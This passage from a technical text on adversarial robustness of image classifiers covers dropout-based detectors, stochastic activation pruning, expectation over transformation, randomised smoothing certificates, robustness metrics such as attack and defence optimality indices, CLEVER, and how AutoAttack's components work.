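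Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, used dropout to detect attacks. They ran each image through the network T = 50 times with different masks and measured how much the outputs varied. If yₜ is the list of class probabilities from pass t, the uncertainty is

U(x) = (1/T) Σ ‖yₜ‖₂² − ‖(1/T) Σ yₜ‖₂²

U is the sum of the variances of the class probabilities across passes. Suppose half the passes give "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, and the other half give "cat" 0.3 and "dog" 0.7. Then U = 0.70 − 0.52 = 0.18. If all passes give the same probabilities, U is zero. The detector flags an image when U exceeds a threshold. The theory is that attacks push images into regions where the network has seen little data and the smaller networks produced by dropout disagree.

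In Feinman and colleagues' own tests, an iterative attack that stopped as soon as the CIFAR-10 network made an error raised the uncertainty of 83% of images, but when the attack continued well past that point, uncertainty rose for only 4%. An attacker can therefore avoid this detector by pushing the image deeper into the wrong class, where predictions under different dropout masks agree again. To cover this gap, they added a second signal that measures how close the network's internal response to an image is to its responses to training images of the predicted class. Their headline result for CIFAR-10, an 85.5% chance of ranking a random adversarial image above a random harmless one, is for both signals together.

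Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested the dropout uncertainty signal separately. Their attack looks for the smallest ℓ2 change that makes the network give a chosen wrong answer. When the attack ignored the detector, the detector caught 75% of the adversarial examples on handwritten digits and 95% on CIFAR-10. When they first tried to fool the network and the detector together, the detector still caught 60%. The combined objective was hard to optimise because the uncertainty is computed from probabilities, which can vary by several orders of magnitude.

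They then left the detector out of the objective. They sampled K dropout masks, held them fixed and minimised the average loss over the K resulting networks. An image that gets the same wrong answer under enough different masks will probably get it under a new one too, so its uncertainty is low. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

The dropout detector did make the attack harder. The average ℓ2 change rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on digits, where it was becoming visible, and about fivefold to 1.1 on CIFAR-10, where it was still imperceptible. One other detector required slightly larger changes on digits (3.81), but on CIFAR-10 the dropout detector was by far the most effective of the ten that Carlini and Wagner tested, and they called it the only one "not completely broken". Random masks force attackers to find examples that transfer between networks, and attackers who can do this hardly need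 the defender's weights. On digits, examples made against a separately trained copy succeeded 90% of the time, or 98% with changes 15% larger.

### Defensive dropout and activation pruning

Wang and colleagues proposed defensive dropout, which keeps dropout on at prediction time so that the attacker never knows which smaller network will classify the image. The developer first trains the network at the dropout rate that gives the best accuracy, then raises the prediction-time rate until accuracy on clean images has fallen as far as they will accept.

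On handwritten digits, a dropout rate of 0.5 at prediction time cut the success rate of Carlini and Wagner's attack from 100% to 13.9% and reduced clean accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the attack still succeeded on 43.3% of attempts. Wang and colleagues let the attacker know everything about the network and the dropout rates, and computed the attack's gradients on randomly sampled smaller networks. They attribute the protection to the large variance of these gradients, but they do not describe averaging them.

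The digit results may be a sign of gradient masking. Carlini and Wagner's attack always succeeded without dropout, but against the defended networks it did worse than FGSM (16.4%) and a third attack (26.8%). The comparison is imperfect because the networks had different training dropout rates and the attacks had different limits. Still, when the strongest attack becomes the weakest, the defence has probably disrupted its search for adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner's method of optimising over many dropout masks would probably work here too, since it already produces images that fool a network under almost any mask.

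Dhillon and colleagues' stochastic activation pruning (SAP) also switches off units at random, but it favours those with large outputs. For a layer with outputs h₁, …, hₙ, it draws r units with replacement, choosing unit j each time with probability

pⱼ = |hⱼ| / (|h₁| + … + |hₙ|)

Stochastic activation pruning draws units from a layer r times, with replacement, and each unit's chance of being picked on a draw, pⱼ, is proportional to the size of its output. It sets the units it never drew to zero and divides each of the others by its chance of being kept, 1 − (1 − pⱼ)ʳ, so that the average output stays the same. Suppose a layer has outputs 4, 3, 2 and 1, and r is 4. The largest has an 87% chance of being kept and becomes 4.6 if it is. The smallest has a 34% chance and becomes 2.9.

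Because the large outputs mostly survive, a developer can add SAP to a trained network without retraining it. Dhillon and colleagues justify the randomness with game theory. In a contest where one player's gain is the other's loss, the best strategy is often to choose at random, because the opponent can exploit any fixed choice. In their tests, SAP improved accuracy under attack, and adding it to an adversarially trained network raised accuracy by almost eight points at perturbations of 16 and 32 steps out of 255.

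### Averaging the gradient over many draws

A randomised network gives a different gradient each time, so a single one may point the wrong way. Athalye and others had already introduced a remedy in 2017, called expectation over transformation. Suppose the defence applies a random transformation t to the input before the network f classifies it. The attacker aims at the average output over all transformations, and the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients:

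∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) · (∇f(t₁(x)) + … + ∇f(tₖ(x)))

At each PGD step, the attacker draws k random transformations, computes a gradient for each and updates the input using the average gradient. The same method works when the randomness is inside the network, as with dropout.

Suppose the loss rises with each colour value at a true slope of 1, but the randomness adds noise with a standard deviation of 3 to each measured slope. With one draw, the attacker gets the direction right for 63% of the values. The other 37% move the wrong way and cancel part of the effect, leaving about a quarter of it. Averaging ten draws reduces the noise by a factor of √10, so 85% of the directions are right and 71% of the effect remains. With 100 draws, almost all of the effect remains. If a defence doubles the noise, the attacker needs four times as many draws for the same accuracy, but the adversarial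 examples still exist. A large gradient variance is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

Athalye and colleagues used this method to break SAP, averaging ten draws at every step. They also had to fix exploding gradients, which occurred because SAP divides by a unit's chance of being kept, and that chance is close to zero for units with tiny outputs. SAP's accuracy on CIFAR-10 then fell to 9% at ε = 0.015 and to 0% at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255). Even when they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten, accuracy at ε = 0.031 stayed below 10%.

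They blame the original evaluation for taking only a single gradient step. This is not quite fair, because Dhillon and colleagues also averaged gradients over random draws and tried an iterative attack, which they found noisy and computationally demanding. The later attack probably succeeded because it combined averaging with enough steps and usable gradients.

Randomly resizing the image failed in the same way. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) scaled each ImageNet picture to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels and placed it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame. The paper reported that iterative attacks computed on one fixed pattern had almost no effect on the defended models. Its strongest attack used a small set of fixed patterns and left accuracy at 32.8%. The paper described attacks over many more patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye and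 colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% at ε = 0.031 by sampling new patterns at each step of their attack, without having to try all 12,528 combinations of size and position.

Other defences inject Gaussian noise. One, described in *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019), adds it before every convolutional layer. Popovic and colleagues say that the robustness of such defences often comes mainly from obscured gradients. Standard tools now account for this. Al-Najjar and Jelasity, in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, explain that one of AutoAttack's main attacks averages gradients over several random passes before its search begins.

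### Drawing one model at random

A randomised ensemble picks one of its members at random for each query, so it needs no more compute than a single model, whereas a voting ensemble has to run every member. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020), by Pinot and colleagues, gives a theoretical argument for this kind of defence.

Randomness at prediction time can help with the two cat-or-dog classifiers from the previous section, whose weights have the same sign at half of the positions. Suppose both give a cat image a score of 0.9. An attacker can shift either score by 0.96, which is enough to fool that classifier, but no perturbation within the budget can shift both scores by more than 0.48 at once. If the defender picks one of the two classifiers at random, the attacker has to guess which, and the prediction is right half the time.

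Averaging the two scores works even better. The attacker can shift the average by at most 0.48, which leaves it above zero, so the ensemble always answers "cat". With starting scores of 0.45, as in the previous section, the average and the random draw both fail. In this example, the random draw beats either member alone but never beats the average.

The robustness of a randomised ensemble is also easy to overestimate. The averaged gradient of the two classifiers is zero wherever their signs differ, so an attacker who follows it shifts both scores by 0.48 and fools neither. An evaluator would report 100% robust accuracy, although attacking either member alone would show that the true figure is 50%. Expectation over transformation is therefore not enough, and the attack has to search for the perturbation that fools as many members as possible. In 2022, Dbouk and Shanbhag published an attack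 designed for randomised ensembles.

### Attackers who retry and evaluators who can't

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, argue that developers should avoid randomness where they can. One reason is that an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly. If a random classifier is right with probability p on each try, it is right on all N tries with probability only pᴺ, whereas a deterministic classifier gives the same answer every time.

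They also tested whether randomness makes single attacks harder, by fixing the random seed of three defences so that each always used the same noise. The first defence, randomised smoothing, takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the image. With about five or more copies, the fixed and random versions were equally robust to PGD. The second defence adds noise and then removes it with a model of natural images. Its two versions were also nearly identical in robustness.

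The third, DiffPure, uses a diffusion model to remove the noise, and randomness did seem to matter here. Robust accuracy was 67% with one fixed noise pattern, 83% with two alternating patterns and 88% with fully random noise. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from removing the noise. Three alternating patterns were enough to reach 88%, and an attacker who knows there are only three can average over all of them. Part of the 21-point gap may therefore come from an attack that works poorly when gradients change.

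Randomness also makes evaluation harder. It hides whether the loss is smooth and weakens the black-box attacks that evaluators use to check for gradient masking, so evaluators often have to design a new attack for each kind of randomness. The same interference does help defend against attackers who can only send queries.

Deterministic defences allow a simple check of whether PGD misses vulnerable images. Lucas and colleagues choose one to six directions around an image, test a grid of points along them and compare the result with PGD in the same small space. On an undefended network, PGD with 20 restarts found every vulnerable image that any method found. On a network with a defence known to mask gradients, the grid found 95%, PGD with 20 restarts found 91%, and a single run of PGD found 63%. Lucas and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a randomised defence also test a deterministic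 version.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing is the main method that uses randomness to guarantee robustness. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter set out the standard version in 2019. The method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy with an ordinary network and returns the most common answer. If the most common class leads by a large enough margin, no small change to the image can alter the result.

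A network with a flat boundary between two classes shows where the guarantee comes from. Suppose the image lies at distance d from the boundary. Noise leaves it on the correct side with probability p = Φ(d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Turning this around gives the distance to the boundary:

radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

A flat boundary is the worst case, so this radius also applies to real networks, whose boundaries are curved. If a network's top class has probability p under noise, no change with an ℓ2 norm below the radius can alter the winner of the vote. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. With p = 0.6, it falls to 0.13.

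*Position* (2025) gives a more general formula that also uses the probability of the second most common class:

radius = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.8 and p₂ = 0.1, this gives 0.53. The simpler formula assumes that the second class gets all of the remaining 0.2 and gives 0.42.

No one can compute these probabilities exactly for a deep network, so the developer estimates p from a sample and uses a cautious lower bound. Even if all n copies agree, the bound at 99.9% confidence is only 0.001^(1/n). This limits the radius that a given number of copies can certify:

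| Noisy copies, all agreeing | Lower bound on p | Radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 99.93% | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 1.91 |

Each copy requires a full run of the network, so certifying a single image can take thousands of times as much computation as classifying it normally. The guarantee also requires fresh noise. When Lucas and colleagues fixed the seed, the certificate no longer held, because an attacker could optimise against the known noise patterns. In practice, however, their attacks did no better with the seed fixed.

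The certificate guarantees that the answer is stable but not that it is correct. Certified accuracy at a given radius is therefore the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose certificate covers at least that radius. It is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, subject to a small chance of error in the sampling. The true figure lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under the best attack, provided that both use the same budget.

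A larger σ increases the radius for a given p but makes the images harder to recognise. In one set of results for handwritten digits in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), heavier noise reduced clean accuracy and improved certified accuracy only at the largest radii. With moderate noise, the network's certified accuracy was 97.4% at radius 0, 23.8% at 1.5 and zero at 1.75. With heavier noise, the figures were 77.0%, 18.6% and 10.0%.

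### Recent certified results

Newer methods run a diffusion model on each noisy copy to remove most of the noise before classifying it. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* reports these certified accuracies for its own version on ImageNet:

| ℓ2 radius | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 79% | 74% | 64% | 56% | 0% |

These radii are small for images of this size. A 224 × 224 image has 150,528 colour values, and changing each by 1/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 1.5. The radius would have to be about 6.1 to cover every change within the usual ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. On the much smaller CIFAR-10 images, a radius of 1.74 would cover the usual budget of 8/255. Certified ℓ2 accuracy is therefore hard to compare with the ℓ∞ scores on RobustBench.

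*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) tries to reduce the computation needed for sampling. It treats the network as linear near each image and calculates the effect of the noise directly, which makes certification almost ten times as fast. The paper reports certified accuracy for the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. On CIFAR-10 this is 84.3% at a radius of 0.5 and 76.1% at 3.0, compared with 69.8% and 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. Such a large improvement needs independent checking, because the certificates may be wrong for images where the linear approximation is poor. The figures also can't be compared with ℓ2 results, since an ℓ1 radius covers fewer perturbations than an ℓ2 radius of the same size.

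Researchers have also tried smoothing outside image classification. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compared certificates with attacks on a system that detects malicious network traffic. Certified accuracy was 59.4% to 81.7%. Of the samples that the system had classified correctly, 91.4% to 100% withstood the attacks. The paper attributes the gap of up to 30 points to the conservative bound that results from using only 200 noisy copies. The attacks probably account for some of the gap too, because the researchers made them against a different model and transferred them. The attacks also used an ℓ∞ budget while the certificates were for ℓ2, so the system's true robust accuracy need not lie between the two figures.

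## Choosing the numbers that describe robustness

We can't tell from a robust accuracy of 70% at a budget of 8/255 whether the other 30% of images failed at 7/255 or at 1/255, or whether the 70% would also withstand 9/255. We can find this out with other measures, and the choice of measure can change which of two models looks better.

Most of the measures start from the smallest perturbation that makes the model wrong on a given input:

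d(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that C(x + δ) ≠ y

If the model misclassifies the unaltered input, d(x) is 0. Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of test inputs with d(x) > ε. The robustness curve plots this share against ε, starting at the clean accuracy and falling towards zero. Measured distances, robust accuracies and curves are all upper bounds on the true ones.

| Measure | Question it answers | Common misuse |
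|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at one budget | How many inputs withstand an attacker with this budget? | Assuming that the ranking holds at other budgets |
| Smallest successful perturbation | How far does the attacker have to change this input? | Averaging without saying how misclassified inputs count |
| Robustness curve | How does accuracy fall as the budget grows? | Comparing models at budgets so large that the right answer has changed |
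| Attack success rate | How often does the attacker get what was sought? | Leaving the denominator unstated |

### Two models and ten images

Suppose an evaluator measures the smallest successful perturbation for two models on the same ten images, in steps of 1/255:

- Model A: 0, 2, 3, 9, 9, 9, 10, 10, 11, 11
- Model B: 0, 0, 4, 6, 7, 7, 14, 15, 16, 18

Counting the images above each budget gives the two curves:

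| Budget | 0 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 40% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Model B | 80% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 10% |

At a perturbation budget of 8, model A has a robust accuracy of 70% and model B has 40%. At 12, B is still at 40% but A has dropped to 0%, because it fails on seven images at budgets between 9 and 11, just beyond the budget that most papers report.

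The median and mean distances rank the two models differently. The median is 9 for A and 7 for B, which favours A, but the mean is 7.4 for A and 8.7 for B, which favours B. If the evaluator leaves out the images that each model misclassifies without any attack, A's median stays at 9 and B's rises to 10.5, so B leads on the median too. B gains more from this exclusion partly because it misclassifies more unaltered images.

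Attack success rates have the same problem. At a budget of 8, the attack on A succeeds on 30% of all ten images if the one A already gets wrong counts as a success, but on 22% of the nine A classifies correctly. For B, the figures are 60% and 50%. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether the original input must be classified correctly for an altered version to count as adversarial. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) divides by all test inputs, so attack success rate and robust accuracy add up to 100%. Either convention works if the paper states it.

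### What the whole curve adds

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, 2019) proposed reporting a robustness curve instead of a single point, and *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* adopted the curve as a main measure the same year. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) showed that the choice of budget and norm can heavily bias comparisons at a single point. It also found that a suitable budget depends on the dataset.

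The curve also helps evaluators find broken attacks. A larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so if measured accuracy rises with the budget, the attack is faulty. Carlini and colleagues recommend extending the curve until the attack succeeds on every image. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture into the same plain grey square, so no classifier can do better than guessing. If an attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images, the evaluator has applied it incorrectly.

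The far end of the curve is less useful for comparing models. Carlini and colleagues say that ℓ∞ noise of 0.2, or 51 steps, makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable, and that some lose their original meaning even at 8 steps. A model that keeps its original answer on such an image may be insensitive to changes in what the image shows.

Drawing a curve with PGD takes more computation than measuring one point, because the evaluator has to repeat the attack at each budget or search for the smallest budget that works on each image. Minimum-norm attacks search directly for the smallest successful perturbation, so the evaluator can draw the whole curve from one run by sorting the distances.

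### Combining attacks image by image

Suppose a model is tested on ten images, and one attack fools it on images 1, 2 and 3 while another fools it on images 1, 4 and 5. The model's accuracy is 70% under each attack, so an evaluator who reports only the stronger attack would give a robust accuracy of 70%. But an attacker can use whichever attack works on each image. The model classifies only images 6 to 10 correctly under both attacks, so the correct figure is 50%.

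The two separate results don't determine the combined one. If both attacks fooled the same three images, it would be 70%, and if they had no images in common, it would be 40%. The evaluator therefore has to keep each attack's result for every image and take the worst:

robust accuracy = mean over x of ( min over attacks a of correct(a, x) )

Here correct(a, x) is 1 if the model still gives the right answer after attack a, and 0 otherwise. For minimum-norm attacks, the equivalent is to keep, for each image, the smallest distance any attack found.

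Carlini and colleagues say that the strongest single attack often comes very close to the combined result. They still prefer the combined result, partly because it keeps researchers from concluding that one defence is better against one attack and a second defence is better against another. That comparison is useless if either attack is weak.

### Sampling error

A test set is a sample, so a different set of images would give a slightly different score. If n images are drawn at random and a share p withstand the attack, the usual 95% margin is

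±1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

For a robust accuracy of 70% measured on 1,000 images, this is about 2.8 percentage points. It is 0.9 points on the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images and 28 points on the ten images above. A paper that tests on 1,000 images therefore can't establish a model's robust accuracy to within a point.

Comparing two models on the same images can be more precise, because only the images where exactly one model withstands the attack affect the difference in robust accuracy. If there are 50 such images out of 1,000, the margin on that difference is about 1.4 points. If there are 200, it is about 2.8 points.

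Testing more images narrows the margin of error around the measured robust accuracy but doesn't correct for a weak attack. An attack that misses a tenth of the vulnerable images will miss about a tenth of them in a larger sample too. The margin covers only the uncertainty from the choice of images, so the true robust accuracy may lie well below the interval.

### Success over repeated attempts

An attacker who can try many times needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

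1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 18% in 10 attempts and 87% in 100. A low success rate per attempt may therefore offer little protection against an attacker who can try many times.

This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which they often aren't. For example, an attempt that fails against a deterministic classifier will fail again if repeated. Targets also differ in difficulty. If attacks succeed 4% of the time on half the targets and never on the other half, the average success rate is still 2%, but 100 attempts on each target will break only 49% of them. An attacker who learns from each failure, however, can do better than the formula predicts.

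The evaluator should say whether a success rate is per attempt or per target. Suppose a test makes 100 attempts on each of ten targets, and 20 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The success rate per attempt is 2%, but the share of targets attacked successfully at least once could be anywhere from 10% to 100%.

Random testing is also a poor substitute for a deliberate search. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attack that searches for one may find it quickly.

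### How close does an attack come to the best one?

A high robust accuracy can mean a strong defence or a weak attack. To measure the strength of attacks, Cinà and colleagues compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks on the same models. Each implementation could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes through the model per image. For every image, they kept the smallest successful perturbation that any implementation had found, and used these distances to plot the lowest curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size that the pool could produce.

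They then scored each attack by how close its own curve came to this one. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, call the lowest curve the attack frontier and the score the Attack Optimality Index (AOI):

AOI = (c · ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (c · ε₀ − area under the frontier)

Here c is the clean accuracy, ε₀ is the budget at which the frontier reaches zero, and both areas cover budgets from 0 to ε₀. An attack scores 100% if it matches the frontier everywhere and 0% if it finds no adversarial examples up to ε₀.

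For model A above, suppose the ten distances are the smallest that any attack found. Then c · ε₀ = 0.9 × 11 = 9.9, and the area under the frontier is 7.4, the same as the mean distance. Suppose a weaker attack needs one more step on each of the seven images with the largest distances. The area under its curve up to ε₀ is 7.9, so its AOI is 2.0/2.5, or 80%. At a budget of 8, robust accuracy is 70% on both curves, so a test at that budget would miss the difference. At 9, robust accuracy is still 70% under the weaker attack but 40% on the frontier.

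In Cinà and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ norm, the one-step attack FGSM fooled the models on 97.6% of images when allowed perturbations of any size. But it needed much larger perturbations than the best attacks, so its average optimality was only 62.9%, compared with 97.6% for the top attack. No attack reached 100% average optimality in any norm, which is a good reason to combine several.

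The software mattered almost as much as the algorithm. Cinà and colleagues tested APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ1 norm. The original code scored 91%, but another library's version scored 26%. That version started each search from five random points by default instead of one, and ran out of passes before it could try smaller budgets. On ImageNet with the ℓ∞ norm, the original code scored only 39%, while a third version with a different default loss reached 97%. A paper that names only the attack therefore omits information readers need to judge the result.

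### Building an attack suite from the index

Scionis and colleagues used the index to choose combinations of attacks. Their pool contained seven minimum-norm attacks, including a version of APGD that they adapted to search for small perturbations. They also ran versions aimed at each of the nine most likely wrong classes and others with new random starts. The pool covered the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, as well as ℓ0, which counts how many values the attacker changes.

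They collected 30 robust models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, and attacked 1,000 images per model in each norm. They used 17 of the models to build the attack suites and kept the other 13 for testing. The program starts with an empty suite and repeatedly adds computation to whichever attack raises the average AOI most per extra query, where a query is one forward or backward pass. They saved the suites at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each larger suite extends the smaller one, so an evaluator can start with the smallest and continue only if the result is unclear.

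The suites worked about as well on the 13 held-out defences as on the 17 models used to build them, with average AOIs that differed by less than 0.4 points. Scionis and colleagues also compared the suites with AutoAttack, and the table gives the results for the largest suite on the held-out defences. The averages for AutoAttack come from the paper's figures for individual models.

| Norm | Mean AOI, AutoAttack | Mean AOI, new suite | New suite at least as good, whole curve | New suite at least as good, standard budget |
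|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| ℓ2 | 97.1% | 99.6% | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2% | 99.6% | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The advantage is clearest for ℓ2, where the new suite also lowered robust accuracy at the standard budget by an average of 1.5 points. For ℓ∞, the most widely used norm, AutoAttack was stronger at the standard budget by an average of 0.2 points and used at most 6,691 queries on any held-out model. Those queries cover only one budget, while the new suite produces the whole curve.

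The way whole curves were compared also favours the new suites somewhat. AutoAttack doesn't search for the smallest perturbation, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets per model and joined the points with straight lines. They also measured it against a frontier built from their own pool, which did not include AutoAttack. These choices may partly explain the small ℓ∞ gap in mean AOI. For ℓ0, there is no AutoAttack result to compare with, and the new suite scored between 98.1% and 99.8% on the held-out models.

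### Ranking defences without choosing a budget

Scionis and colleagues also ranked the defences themselves. For each image, they took the largest of the distances measured on the different models. These distances form the defence frontier, the curve of an imaginary model that is as robust on every image as the best real one. The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) compares a model with this frontier:

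DOI = area under the model's curve / area under the defence frontier

If the distances for models A and B above list the images in the same order, taking the larger distance for each image gives 0, 2, 4, 9, 9, 9, 14, 15, 16 and 18, with a mean of 9.6. A's DOI is 7.4/9.6, or 77%, and B's is 91%, even though A is far ahead at the standard budget. All models in a pool share the same denominator, so the DOI ranks them by their mean smallest successful perturbation. The evaluator no longer has to choose a budget, but it is also a choice to give every step of the budget equal weight, including steps so large that the right answer may have changed.

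Scionis and colleagues ranked the models by accuracy under AutoAttack at ten budgets to see how much the ranking depends on the budget. With the ℓ2 norm on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defences moved by at least five places. With the ℓ∞ norm on ImageNet, all ten defences moved by at least two.

Not all of these changes in rank reflect important differences. Many of the models have similar scores, and the margin of error on 1,000 images is almost three points, so some may have changed places by chance. Under ℓ∞, Scionis and colleagues found just one pair of models whose order reversed only above the standard budget. The results are good evidence against relying on exact ranks, but weaker evidence that leaderboards often favour the wrong model at larger ℓ∞ budgets.

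The choice of norm made a larger difference. A CIFAR-10 model by Gowal and colleagues, trained against ℓ∞ attacks, had the highest DOI for ℓ∞ but came 13th for ℓ0, 14th for ℓ1 and 16th for ℓ2. A model trained against ℓ1 attacks came first for ℓ1, third for ℓ0 and ℓ2, and 16th for ℓ∞. An average over budgets within one norm is therefore a poor guide to robustness in another.

### Why a high index is no guarantee

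An AOI of 99% means that an attack came close to the best result in its pool, which may be far from the true optimum. For example, every gradient attack in a pool might fail in the same way on the rounded cat-or-dog classifier from the first section. The attacks would then all match the frontier and score close to 100%, even though a small change could still fool the model.

Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their pool can't reliably test defences that mask gradients, because it contains only white-box gradient attacks. Their results include a milder example of this problem on an ImageNet model. The largest suite had an AOI of 99.4% and left 33.1% of the images correctly classified at 4/255, but AutoAttack left only 32.2%. The test used 1,000 images, so AutoAttack must have broken at least nine that the suite missed.

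The same limit applies to a shortcut they recommend. They say an evaluator can reject a new defence if its curve after 4,000 queries is already lower than an established defence's curve after 12,000, because more queries can only lower the new defence's curve further. This is a sensible way to save computation, but the established defence's curve is also an upper bound, and a better attack might lower it below the new defence's curve. Certified accuracy avoids this problem because it is a lower bound on robustness.

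### CLEVER, a score without attacks

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) had earlier tried to estimate such a lower bound for large networks without running any attack. Their score, CLEVER, relies on the fact that if the predicted class leads another class by a margin g, and no change near the image can reduce that margin faster than a rate L, an attacker needs a perturbation of at least g/L to close it.

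For the original cat-or-dog classifier, the margin is the score of 0.9 and L is the sum of the absolute weights, 30.72, so the bound is 0.9/30.72, or about 7.5 steps of 1/255. This bound is exact because a linear model has the same slope everywhere. The slope of a deep network varies, and no one can check it at every point near an image. Weng and colleagues therefore estimated the steepest slope by measuring slopes at 500 batches of 1,024 random points, keeping the steepest from each batch and applying extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to the results.

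On two of the three ImageNet networks tested, the score was below the distance found by attacks for at least 96% of images. On the third, Inception v3, it exceeded the ℓ2 distance found by Carlini and Wagner's attack for 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class. A true lower bound cannot exceed the size of a successful perturbation, so the score was too high for those images.

Goodfellow (2018) objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". He showed that adding a staircase function to a vulnerable network makes the slope zero at almost every sampled point, so CLEVER rates the network as highly robust. Rounding errors in a computer can have a similar effect without warning.

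Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that CLEVER is meant for designers who know how their network processes an image. When computing the slope, such a designer can treat the staircase as if it left the image unchanged. They tested this on 100 ImageNet images with a defence that reduces the number of colour levels. For the most likely wrong class, the average score fell from 0.142 without the defence to 0.102 with it, so the masking no longer inflated the score. This works for Goodfellow's staircase because the designer knows it is there, but it doesn't help with rounding errors that nobody has noticed. Even with accurate slopes, the score remains an estimate.

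## Running the standard attacks and reading the leaderboards

An evaluator who chooses the attacks and tunes their settings can easily make a defence look stronger than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tried to remove most of these choices. Their suite, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with the same settings on every image classifier:

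1. Auto-PGD (APGD in the previous section) takes 100 steps to raise the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss.
2. Auto-PGD runs again with a different loss, taking 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes.
3. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, again for nine wrong classes.
4. Square Attack searches at random with up to 5,000 queries and uses no gradients.

The nine classes are the wrong ones that the model scores highest on the unaltered image, which on CIFAR-10 means every wrong class. Each attack runs only on the images where the earlier attacks failed. This gives the same result as running all four on every image and counting the worst outcome for each, but takes less computation, especially on weak models.

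### How Auto-PGD adapts its step size

At a budget of 8/255, Auto-PGD starts with a step size of 16/255, the full width of the permitted range, so that it can explore the range before settling on one region. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size was not halved at that check. After halving, it continues from the best point found so far.

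If 15 of the first 22 steps raise the loss, that is below the threshold of 16.5, so the step size drops to 8/255. If 15 of the next 19 steps raise the loss, that is above the threshold of 14.25, so the step size stays the same. Auto-PGD also adds momentum, so each move combines three-quarters of the new step with one-quarter of the previous move.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. On average, it left 54.0% of images correctly classified, only slightly fewer than the 54.8% left by the most successful single version of PGD. Its main advantage is that it needs no tuning. Most of the models on which Auto-PGD did worse masked their gradients, and on those models PGD worked best with a very large fixed step.

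### Why the suite needs four attacks

PGD can fail with the cross-entropy loss when a model is very confident. Suppose a network's three highest logits (raw scores) for an image are 5 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and 1 for "frog". Multiplying all logits by 1,000 doesn't change any prediction, but the probability of "dog" relative to "cat" falls to e^−1000, which a computer stores as zero. The gradient of the loss is then also zero, so PGD can't update the image.

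The second run of Auto-PGD therefore uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR). In its basic form, this is

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong logit) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest logits. In the example, DLR is −(5 − 4)/(5 − 1) = −0.25 both before and after the multiplication. It becomes positive only when a wrong class has the highest logit. AutoAttack uses a variant with the logit of a chosen wrong class in the numerator.

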